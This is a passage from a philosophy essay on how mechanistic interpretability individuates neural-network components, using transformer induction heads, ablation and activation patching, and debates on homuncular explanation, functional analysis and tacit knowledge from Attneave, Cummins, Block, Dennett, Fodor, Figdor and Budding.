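# What Makes Something a Component: Individuating Parts in Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

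## Background: the parts of a transformer and four ways to tell them apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by dividing it into parts and working out what each part contributes. Such explanations are needed because nobody writes down how the network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers on which the network's behaviour depends. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

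*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three steps for interpreting a network: decompose it, form hypotheses about what the pieces do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. It defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

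Decomposing a network raises the philosophical problem of what counts as one of its parts. Networks have designed parts (neurons, attention heads, layers), but a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers posit other parts, which may spread over many neurons. A component is any part that an explanation of a network posits, whether or not it coincides with a neuron, head or layer. Its individuation is whatever makes it the component it is: where it ends, and when two components count as the same. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network at its joints, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide it.

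### What a transformer consists of

Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

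The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. Each block of a standard transformer contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text through several attention heads that run in parallel. The MLP layer consists of neurons and processes each position separately. After the last block, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

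A head's output at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The shares come from a comparison between a "query" vector, $W_Q x_i$, and a "key" vector, $W_K x_j$. The better the two match, the larger the share. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where the head copies from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies and what effect the copy has. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large share. The vocabulary is a leftover from research on information retrieval and memory, and Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, warn against taking "query", "key" or "attention" literally.

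The four matrices are part of the network's weights, the numbers set during training that then stay the same for every text. The residual stream, the attention shares and the outputs of neurons are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. Explanations of transformers posit both lasting components, such as a head, and temporary ones, such as the vector a head adds to the residual stream.

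### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, the best-known components of transformers, in very small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the logit of B.

Two heads in different layers produce this effect. In the sequence A B … A, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds a transformed copy of the information there to the residual stream at the current position. The residual stream at B then contains the information that the preceding token was A. In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at the final position from the token there, A, and its keys at all earlier positions from the information about preceding tokens. The query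 matches the key at B's position because A precedes B. The head therefore attends to B, and its $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices copy B's identity to the final position in a form that raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues describe shifting the keys by one token as the central trick.

The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A at first have no information in common. Experiments in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) support this. One-layer models showed little in-context learning, defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They acquired it when the researchers changed the architecture so that each key included some of the preceding token's key, which performed the function of a previous-token head without adding one.

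These models' errors are also informative. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed during training. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before, so the model predicted it again.

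### Ablation and interchange

To test whether a component does what a hypothesis claims, researchers intervene on it. In an ablation, they remove or neutralise the component, for example by replacing its output with zeros, and look at what changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and found that, in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They ran no ablations on their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

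An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component does. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that zeroing the strongest induction head impaired copying clearly in some small open models but only weakly in the GPT-2 family. Zeroing the MLP layer at the same depth often had an equal or larger effect. In one model, it changed the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. These figures don't show that the MLP layer acts as an induction head, since it may instead supply something that copying needs. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because a second head with the same function may take over.

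An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more specific. It replaces an internal state's value with the one it would have had on another input, then lets the rest of the computation run. Suppose a text contains D B and ends in A. An induction head should not raise B's logit here, because A never preceded B. Suppose we then replace the mark at B's position with the mark from a text in which A did precede B. If the account of the mechanism is right, the head will now attend to B and raise its logit. This result would link the behaviour to that particular state and to what varies in it.

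### Which component is this?

A researcher who finds an induction head can identify it by its location. Elhage and colleagues, for example, label one of their induction heads 1:8, meaning head 8 in layer 1, counting layers from 0. A location is exact, and experimenters need one to ablate a component, but it is less useful for deciding whether two components are the same. Ordinary language models tested in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) had 13 to 15 induction heads each, so heads in many locations did the same job. A head can also be copied to a new location. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that gain layers partway through training. Most of the strongest induction heads in the grown models were copies of early induction heads that had then been trained further. We can't tell from layer numbers whether such a copy is the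 same component as its original. Even the division into heads depends partly on how we describe the model. In the original account of the transformer, the outputs of all heads in a layer are stacked and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which leaves the computation unchanged.

Researchers usually sort components by causal role, meaning what causes a component's states and what those states cause. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head this way. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time ("prefix matching"), and its output must raise that token's logit ("copying"). This test can be applied to a model of any size without first decoding its weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used it to check whether certain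 "opinion heads", which become active when a prompt hints at an answer, were merely induction heads. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both parts, but none of the ten strongest opinion heads did, so the test separates components that a looser description might have grouped together.

Heads with the same role can still work differently inside. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. An earlier head attends from the final A back to the previous A and copies that token's *position* to the end of the text. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. This raises B's logit as before, but B doesn't have to carry information about the token before it. By the test on random tokens, both kinds of head are the same kind of component.

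Describing the difference between them requires discussing the internal states themselves. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the internal state or structure that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates this with the lines on a map and the territory they stand for. Interpretability researchers tend to use "feature" for both. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, the vector that the previous-token head adds at B's position is a vehicle, and a natural candidate for its content is that A came immediately before.

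Syntactic individuation sorts vehicles by their form, which consists of properties that the network's own processing responds to and that a researcher can specify without mentioning what the vehicles represent. "Syntactic" here describes internal states, not the grammar of the text, and induction heads work even on strings of random tokens, which have no grammar. Philosophers also use the word in a stronger sense, which the induction head does not require. The small models' induction heads respond to a match between the present token and a mark, and Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule holds whichever tokens A and B are. The specific numbers that make up the mark don't matter either. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Each vector would have new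 coordinates but would still match the same queries. A state's form, in the relevant sense, is therefore its relation to the weights that read it. By this criterion, GPT-2's heads count as a different type from the small models' heads because they match positions rather than tokens.

The remaining answer, semantic individuation, sorts components by what they represent. It would identify a head as the component that represents that B followed A. This approach has some appeal in larger models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passes the test on random tokens and also takes part in translation. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word that comes next in meaning. "Responds to a repeated token" is too narrow to describe this head, because a French word and its English equivalent are different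 tokens. A description in terms of meaning covers both behaviors, but a formal description might too. Olsson and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may give equivalent words similar vectors, in which case the head would still be matching vectors, but they could not yet reverse-engineer such heads to find out. It is also hard to determine exactly what a component represents. When the model wrongly predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs", its internal state may represent that "Dursley" followed "Mrs" before, which is true, or that "Dursley" comes next, which is false. The causal facts about the head are the same on either interpretation.

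Of the four criteria, interpretability research relies most on causal role, which requires the least knowledge of a component's internals. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) grants that researchers should in principle identify induction heads by their mechanism, but selects them by a prefix-matching score. Homuncular explanation, from the philosophy of psychology, provides a respectable precedent for stopping at causal role. It divides a capacity among simpler subsystems and need not specify the form of their internal states. The two kinds of induction head give a first idea of what explanations of transformers would lose by stopping there too. Exchanging the predecessor mark at B's position, as in the intervention described above, should change the prediction in the small models but leave GPT-2's second mechanism unaffected, because that mechanism doesn't use the mark.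 Someone who knows only the heads' common role can predict that both kinds will raise the logit of B, but can't anticipate this difference.

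## Homuncular explanation and where it stops

Homuncular explanation takes its name from the mistake of explaining what a person can do by supposing that a little man (in Latin, "homunculus") in the person's head can do it. For example, a theorist might explain sight by saying that the eyes send an image to some place in the brain, where an inner viewer looks at it. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, notes that Descartes already warned against this viewer, and that similar figures survive in psychology under names such as the "central executive", which selects a person's actions. The respectable form of homuncular explanation still uses little men, but each of them does less than the whole person does.

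### The regress objection and the reply

The objection to the inner viewer runs as follows:

1. A theorist explains a person's ability to see by positing an inner agent who sees.
2. Seeing needs an explanation whoever does it, so the inner agent's ability needs one as much as the person's did.
3. The theorist has only one explanation of seeing, namely that something inside the seer sees.
4. The inner agent must therefore contain a further agent who sees, and so on without end.
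5. No brain can hold an endless series of agents, and if the series stops somewhere, the last agent's ability to see has no explanation.

So the theorist has not explained seeing. The weak point is step 3, because a theorist may posit inner agents that lack the ability being explained. The psychologist Fred Attneave made this reply in 1961, writing that a regress threatens "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted in Nizami). Attneave would even allow homunculi inside homunculi, as long as each one has some functions that the next smaller one lacks. If a person has finitely many functions and every step inward removes at least one, the series has to end.

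Nizami thinks that this reply merely assumes the regress is finite. He argues that a homunculus that leaves some of its functions to the one inside it controls that much less itself, and that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons as the homunculi do. He compares the proposal to an army, whose officers form a chain of command without being inside one another, and objects that Attneave has substituted one form of organisation for another. But the reply works because of that substitution. The regress arose because each agent had to contain a complete copy of the ability, and an army has no such copies because no platoon commander can do what the division does.

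Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, illustrated such an explanation with a story. When we intend to tie our shoes, a little man in the head fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes* from his library. He reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, then pushes a button labelled with the same words, which makes wheels and levers move the hand. When he reaches the final word, "end", he puts the book back. In a version with a larger staff, the little man calls a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who directs workers to flex fingers or search the incoming signals for traces of a shoelace.

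As it stands, the story breaks Attneave's condition, because reading a manual is harder than tying a shoe, and searching for traces of a shoelace is also a kind of seeing. Fodor acknowledged this. He called the little man a "representative pro tem" for faculties that psychologists cannot yet describe, and held that his theory's explanatory power came from the instructions. On this view, a homunculus is a placeholder for a part of the system that does a certain job in a way nobody has yet explained.

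William Lycan, who later defended homuncular explanation under that name, asked for a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, quotes him and finds three conditions in this tradition. The parts' capacities must differ from the whole's, they must be simpler, and the theorist must repeat the division until no part needs any intelligence. Daniel Dennett says that theorists "discharge" the homunculi when they complete this last step.

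### Cummins's functional analysis

"Simpler" and "part" are vague, and Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, offered a more exact account that doesn't rely on homunculi. Suppose a system *a* has a disposition *d*, such as the ability to multiply. Analysing *d* means finding other dispositions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, of *a* or of its components, whose "programmed" exercise results in or amounts to an exercise of *d*. Cummins uses "programmed" to mean organised in a way that one could write down as a program or flow chart. His plainest example is an assembly line, which can produce a car, say, because each worker or machine can perform one task and the tasks happen in the right order.

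A definition of function follows from this. Suppose an account *A* explains how a system *s* is able to do ψ. Relative to *A*, the function of a part *x* is to do φ if *x* can do φ in *s* and *A* successfully explains ψ partly in terms of that ability. For example, the heart pumps and also makes a noise. Pumping is its function relative to an account of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body, since the noise plays no part in that account.

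Cummins's definition bears on what makes something a component. He remarks that nobody doubts glial cells are part of the brain. That depends on their location, whereas whether they belong to the nervous system depends on whether their capacities help explain how an animal responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements. A part also does not have to be indispensable. The left kidney removes waste from the blood even though the right one could normally manage alone, a case Cummins uses against philosophers who had defined a function as a necessary condition. Likewise, an attention head can be a component even if it has a backup.

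Some functional analyses posit no parts. In Cummins's example, a cook who knows nothing about baking makes a cake by following a recipe, and the same person performs every step. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* accordingly separates two questions about a capacity: which other capacities of the whole system underlie it, and what the system consists of. Answering the first may leave the second open. Homuncular explanation answers both because it assigns each simpler capacity to a subsystem.

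In the 1970s, John Haugeland also distinguished between morphological and systematic explanation. A bundle of optical fibres can carry an image because each fibre carries light and the fibres have the same arrangement at both ends. This explanation is morphological because it cites a structure and what the pieces can do. An explanation of a car engine is systematic because the pieces do different jobs and each depends on what the others deliver. In a systematic explanation, there is always a question about the form in which the pieces pass things to one another, even if the theorist leaves it unanswered. The question doesn't arise for the fibres, since they pass nothing to one another. Cummins's example of a circuit diagram shows how easily a theorist can leave the question unanswered, since each symbol stands for any object with the right capacity.

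### A multiplier taken down to its gates

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a simple machine that multiplies *m* by *n* by adding *m* to zero *n* times. It has three registers, or storage places. M and N hold the two numbers, and A will hold the answer. The machine first sets A to 0 and checks whether N contains 0. If so, it stops. If not, it subtracts 1 from N, adds the number in M to A, and checks N again. Only the machine as a whole multiplies, while its parts add, subtract 1, set a register to 0 and test for 0.

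Addition can be divided in turn. Block's adder adds two single-digit binary numbers by sending both digits to each of two small devices called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An EXCLUSIVE-OR gate outputs 1 if the inputs differ, and 0 if they are the same. The EXCLUSIVE-OR gate supplies the right-hand digit of the sum, and the AND gate supplies the left-hand digit, or carry. Adding 1 and 1 therefore gives "10", which is two in binary notation.

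Multiplying 1 by 2 needs only two additions, both within the power of this adder:

| Stage | N afterwards | Addition | AND gate (left digit) | EXCLUSIVE-OR gate (right digit) | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | none | – | – | 0 |
| First pass | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| Second pass | 0 | 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

N now contains 0, so the machine stops with "10", or two, in the answer register. To multiply 3 by 2, it would have to add 11 to 11 on the second pass. The left column would then contain three 1s, including the carried 1, but Block's adder accepts only two digits, so an engineer would combine two such adders with a further gate. Subtracting 1 and testing for 0 need their own circuits, but no part of the machine has to understand arithmetic.

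The example also shows when an explanation begins to specify the form of internal states. The program requires only that each register contain some representation of a number, so it would run equally well on tally marks. If N started with two strokes, each pass would erase one and copy the stroke in M into A. But the adder needs binary digits in a fixed order. Block makes a similar point with two multipliers that take and return decimal numbers. One converts them to binary, multiplies and converts back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They always give the same output for the same input, yet Block does not count them as computationally equivalent.

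The difference matters when something breaks. If the AND gate sticks at 0, the machine still gets 1 × 1 right, because that calculation needs no carry, but it answers 0 for 1 × 2. A tally machine could not fail this way, because it has no carry. So someone who knew only that the machine multiplies by repeated addition could not have predicted the error.

Block considers a gate that outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If we count 4 volts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, it is an AND gate. If we swap the labels, the same hardware is an inclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing about 4 volts makes it a 1, and according to Block, we assign "1" to whichever state has the right role in an AND gate, which is to be the output when both inputs are in that state and at no other time.

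The same exercise works for the whole adder. If 4 volts counts as 1, the circuit adds two digits. If the assignment is swapped everywhere, so that 4 volts counts as 0, the same circuit adds two digits and then one more: 0 and 0 give 1, 0 and 1 give 2, and 1 and 1 give 3. The wiring and the voltages are identical on both readings. To explain how the machine multiplies, we would choose the reading on which the circuit simply adds, much as we cite the heart's pumping rather than its noise to explain circulation. The circuit's component type therefore depends partly on the larger capacity it helps to explain.

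### Where the division may stop

Dennett, whose essays on the subject are collected in *Brainstorms* (1978), holds that the theorist may stop on reaching homunculi so simple that a machine could replace them. One of his examples is a homunculus who need only remember whether to say yes or no when asked. As Figdor reports his reasoning, the explanation must go this far because it would beg the question if its lowest-level tasks still required intelligence.

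Dennett's rule covers how much each subsystem must be able to do, but not the messages that subsystems exchange. The homunculus who answers yes or no has to receive a question and send a reply that another homunculus can use. The reply could be a voltage, a chemical or a word, and it could be one signal or a pattern across thousands of cells. The omission suited Dennett, who disagreed with Fodor about whether thinking requires an inner language.

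Block stops decomposing at what he calls primitive processors. A processor is primitive if cognitive science has to describe what it does but another science, such as electronics or physiology, has to explain how it does it. In an ordinary computer, the gates are primitive. One of Block's gates consists of switches and an electromagnet. In another, a cat on a leash strains hard enough to lift a barrier for a third mouse only if it sees two other mice released. Both have the input-output behaviour of an AND gate, so they count as the same primitive processor even though they work differently.

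The lowest level of this analysis depends on how the machine is built. If each gate of the adder were itself a computer, the primitive processors would be the gates inside those computers. Cummins reaches a similar stopping point using a different criterion. He would continue the analysis until general laws of nature directly explain the remaining capacities, as Archimedes' principle explains why an object less dense than water rises in it.

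Block's rule requires more detail about internal states than Dennett's does. Anyone who follows the multiplier down to its gates has to say that the adder works on binary digits, and which digits go where. This leaves open what a 1 physically is, which Block regards as irrelevant to the computation. It also leaves open what the digits stand for. We can learn from a description of the gates when a 1 comes out, but not what makes "10" in the answer register represent the number two.

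That second gap concerns intentionality, the property of being about something, which Block separates from intelligence. Words on a page are about things, and some philosophers say the same of tree rings, which indicate a tree's age, but neither is intelligent. A theorist can therefore discharge every intelligent homunculus and still have to explain content. Nizami complains that Attneave and Dennett fail because they try to reduce intentionality to something without it. The complaint is fair if discharge was supposed to explain content as well as intelligence. But it does not bring back the regress, since a register can store a number without containing a homunculus that reads it.

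Lycan rejected the search for a bottom level, arguing in *Consciousness* (1987) that function and structure are relative to a level. A gate is structure relative to the adder, but a function relative to its switches, and the switches have functions that their metal parts carry out. None of the many levels is privileged, and an explanation can stop at whichever one answers the question at hand. On this view, one can always learn the form of a message by going down a level. But the stopping rule does not specify when this is necessary, so an explanation that never mentions the form of a system's internal states can still be complete for its purpose.

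### Are homunculi idle?

All these rules assume that the parts should be less capable than the whole, which Figdor denies. She argues that scientists routinely ascribe the same capacity to a thing and its parts without weakening their explanations. For example, a machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. In psychology, when Sutton and Barto presented a model of learning in 1981, they ascribed anticipation and prediction to whole animals and suggested that assemblies of neurons might fit the model too. She concludes that the "homuncular fallacy" is not a fallacy, and that the ever less intelligent homunculi meant to avoid it are unnecessary.

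Dennett could answer that the parts have only a diminished version of the capacity, which he once called "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo". Figdor replies that if a theorist can always say a part's memory or prediction isn't genuine, the theory can't be refuted. This is a good reply as far as it goes, because a definition shouldn't settle in advance what neurons can do.

Figdor's case rests partly on *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober 1982), which distinguishes explaining a particular event from explaining a type of process, such as seeing. If surgeons found clever little men in somebody's head, connected to the eyes and muscles, the discovery would help to explain why that person avoids walking into walls. It would not explain what seeing is, since we would still have to ask what seeing is in the little men. Sober therefore concludes that homunculi must be stupid after all. Figdor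 accepts the distinction but thinks that psychologists have another way to explain what a capacity is.

Figdor thinks they can do so with mathematical models. We know what rotation is because we have seen spinning tops and because equations of angular momentum define what counts as rotating, whether the object is a ballerina or a planet. For decisions, she points to the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In this model, someone choosing between two options accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then responds. The model accounts for people making more mistakes when told to hurry. Researchers have since applied it to fruit flies, and they needed experiments to find out whether it fit. Figdor sees no reason why it might not also fit a part of a brain.

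The multiplier helps show how much of this is right. A child who works out 12 × 3 on paper multiplies 2 by 3, then 1 by 3, and puts the digits together to get 36. Here a capacity to multiply explains a capacity to multiply, and the explanation is informative because multiplying single digits is easier. Requiring the parts to have a *different* capacity is therefore too strict. But if we put a second machine inside the first, gave it the same two numbers and let it pass the answer out, we could explain why "10" appeared in the register without learning anything about how to multiply.

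Cummins had already treated the matter as one of degree. For him, an analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated its basic capacities are than the one analysed, the more they differ from it in type, and the more complex the organisation that connects them. His example of a poor analysis explains the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts. The explanation is true but dull, because combining sounds takes hardly any organisation. Figdor's piano string is a similar case. Capacities that depend on organisation, such as multiplication, give much less support to the claim that repetition is harmless.

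Discharge is also harder to give up than Figdor suggests. She asks what would be missing if, wherever scientists ascribed a cognitive capacity to something, they could also explain mechanistically how it had that capacity. Nothing would be missing, but such a series of explanations has to end, and it can't end with a part that predicts because a further part predicts. The last explanation must derive prediction from parts that don't predict, which is what discharge requires. Figdor has shown that the parts need not be less intelligent at every step, and that an unfinished series can be worth having. She allows, for instance, that her models may be only sketches of mechanisms, as some philosophers hold.

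Whether a homunculus is idle depends on what it is for. Fodor used his shoe-tying story to defend an explanation that included a little man, on the ground that the explanation lay in the instructions, though Figdor reads the story as ridicule of little men. A homunculus used as a placeholder is idle only if someone mistakes it for the explanation. Figdor's models also need placeholders, such as "accumulated evidence," which names whatever in the student or the fly rises until it triggers a response. The equations fit equally well whether the running total is held in one state or spread across many.

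## Explaining by function while leaving syntactic form open

Someone who explains a decision by "accumulated evidence" says what an internal state does but not what form it takes. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation is complete, partly because they use the word "syntactic" for two properties, one much easier for a system to have than the other.

### Two strengths of "syntactic"

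In the weaker sense, the one that applies to induction heads, a state's syntactic properties are the non-semantic properties that the system's processing responds to. Drayson argues in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* that cognitive psychologists sort vehicles by these properties, which may be formal, functional or physical, depending on the mechanism that responds to them. One reason for sorting by vehicle is that reference alone is too coarse. Lois Lane's concepts SUPERMAN and CLARK KENT refer to the same man, but she acts on them differently because two vehicles with different causal roles carry the same content.

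The weaker sense also constrains how we count states. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed in 2011 that people are more likely to report seeing a face when more face representations are active in the fusiform face area, a brain region. Drayson objects that the experiments show more neural activity, which isn't the same as more vehicles. The neurons' states would have to differ in a way that matters to a mechanism that reads them to be distinct vehicles, and Rupert gives no reason to think such a mechanism exists. The states may all physically realize a single vehicle.

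The stronger sense is constituent structure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a system has a combinatorial syntax if it uses both atomic and compound representations, and the compound ones have constituents that are themselves atomic or compound. A constituent must also be present whenever the whole is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's view that pictures have parts but no constituents. We can cut a photograph of John anywhere and get a smaller picture, but "John loves Mary" divides into meaningful pieces only at certain places. Fodor also criticised David Hume for confusing complex ideas with sequences of ideas, since a person can think of John and then of tallness without believing that John is tall.

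A simple machine can have the weaker property without the stronger one. Suppose we build a machine that records which of two people loves the other and prints a Valentine's card from that person to the other. It has one storage cell, which holds 1 volt for "John loves Mary" and 2 volts for "Mary loves John". We can sort the machine's states by voltage, which the printing circuits respond to, so the states have syntactic properties in the weaker sense even though no part of the 1-volt state stands for John.

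Suppose a second machine has two cells, one for the lover and one for the beloved, and in each cell 1 volt stands for John and 2 volts for Mary. A single circuit turns the voltage in either cell into a printed name. "John loves Mary" is now 1 volt followed by 2 volts, and "Mary loves John" is the same two voltages in reverse order, so this machine's states have constituents.

The two machines print the same cards, and the difference shows only when we extend or damage them. If Ann joins the group, the first machine needs four more voltages and a new response to each, while the second needs one voltage for Ann and one addition to its printing circuit. For *n* people, the first machine needs *n*(*n* − 1) codes and the second needs *n*, which is 380 versus 20 for a group of twenty. A fault in the response to 1 volt spoils every card that John sends or receives in the second machine, but only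 one kind of card in the first.

### A chess program with no rule about its queen

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor claimed that thinking requires the stronger property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains the idea with Mentalese, a mental language whose words for whales and mammals can combine into a sentence. On this view, a person believes that whales are mammals by standing in the right psychological relation to that sentence.

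Dennett reviewed Fodor's book in "A Cure for the Common Code?", in *Brainstorms*, and drew one of his objections from a conversation with the designer of a chess program. The designer complained of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

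Dennett does not explain how the program came to play like this, but it might score positions partly by counting the squares that its pieces can reach. After both sides have moved the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares from its starting square and thirteen from h5. The program would therefore tend to bring its queen out, even though its scoring rule treats queens no differently from rooks.

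Fodor's account also has trouble with beliefs that nobody has ever put into words. Dennett's example is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which he assumes his readers had held for years without ever formulating it, even unconsciously. Dennett holds that an internal state represents something because of its function within the system. Function depends on structure, since not every structure can perform every function, and a brain as uniform as jelly could not think. Structure therefore limits what a state can represent, but only indirectly, and Dennett accuses Fodor of jumping straight from content to structure.

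Dennett adds that it is either trivial or unproven to claim that inner structures mirror the syntax of a psychologist's calculations. The claim is trivial if we define a state's "syntactic" structure by its function, which comes close to the weaker sense above. If it means more than that, it is an interesting empirical claim, but Fodor had not argued for it. Even if hamsters make decisions as good Bayesians would, weighing evidence by the rules of probability, Dennett does not believe that their brains must contain formulas from probability theory.

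Dennett accepts that an explanation that leaves form open will miss some differences in behavior. He imagines a person, Mary, and two robots. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally runs an equivalent program that computes differently. According to Dennett, all three have the same beliefs, and we can predict their actions equally well from those beliefs. But Sally may hesitate over different problems and make different mistakes from Mary. Dennett replies that belief ascription is not meant to predict such things. Psychologists, however, do want to predict them. A person can divide 67 by 12 by subtracting 12 five times, which leaves 7, or by long division. Dennett agrees that there is a fact about which method a person uses, and says that reaction times and patterns of error often help settle such questions.

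Dennett's "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983) distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation, which helps to classify the chess program. A system represents information explicitly if it contains a structured item, such as a formula, that carries the information and can be read by some mechanism. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. It is tacit if it lies in the way the system works, as the rules of addition do in a pocket calculator that has no list of sums to consult. The program's tendency to move its queen early is closest to tacit. It isn't represented explicitly, and if the program works by counting squares, it doesn't follow logically from the program's rule, which favours early queen moves only in positions where they open up more squares.

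The example supports Dennett's point that we can ascribe a goal to a whole system without finding the goal stored anywhere. It is less useful for explaining a system by its components. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" doesn't specify a function for any subsystem, and a researcher who looked for the part responsible would find only the rule for counting squares. Deleting that rule would also change how the program moves its rooks and bishops. An explanation by components has to describe causes inside the system, even if it posits no inner sentences.

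### Tacit knowledge and common causes

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies worked out what we might be claiming when we give such an explanation. They were answering W. V. Quine, who asked in 1970 how we can tell which rules guide a speaker when many sets of rules fit the speaker's behaviour and the speaker cannot state any of them.

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. One theory of this language has a hundred rules, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another has twenty-one rules: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all the sentences. For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if a single internal state helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences containing a given name, and similarly for each predicate. We could test this by watching what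 she learns or forgets together. If she loses the state for one name, she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. If she instead has a hundred separate abilities, she could lose one and keep the rest. In either case, she doesn't need an inner sentence that states a rule.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's 1990 version of this idea to language models. Davies places tacit knowledge between knowing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A system knows a rule explicitly if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it, as some older AI programs did. It conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. This is a very weak condition, since a network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Tacit knowledge requires the behaviour to have an internal cause that corresponds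 to the rule.

Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Semantic description requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something, as words do. Causal systematicity requires its internal processing to follow the pattern of meaning in those inputs and outputs. All the prompts about the Eiffel Tower should pass through one shared process, which Davies calls a causal common factor, and those about the Brandenburg Gate through another. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers. Syntactic structure requires the network's internal representations of the Eiffel Tower prompts to share a property that sends them all to the same process.

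Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern across many units, would fail the last condition. Such a network might represent coffee with one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern could trigger the same process in both cases. Budding replies that this condition is too strict. Transformers place words with similar meanings near one another in a vector space, and she argues that this closeness can serve the purpose for which Davies required an identical property.

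Closeness alone can't guarantee this, since two nearby vectors may still fall on opposite sides of a boundary that affects the next layer's output. But Budding's case may be stronger than she makes it. In a standard transformer, the first vector for "coffee" is the same in both phrases, apart from any information about position, and the two begin to differ only when attention brings in the context. Even then, different vectors can have an identical property. For example, a later component that multiplies a vector's first number by 1 and its second by 0, then adds the results, gets 3 from both (3, 1) and (3, 5). These vectors share the only property to which the component responds, which is all that syntax in the weaker sense requires. Experiments would have to establish whether trained networks contain such shared properties.

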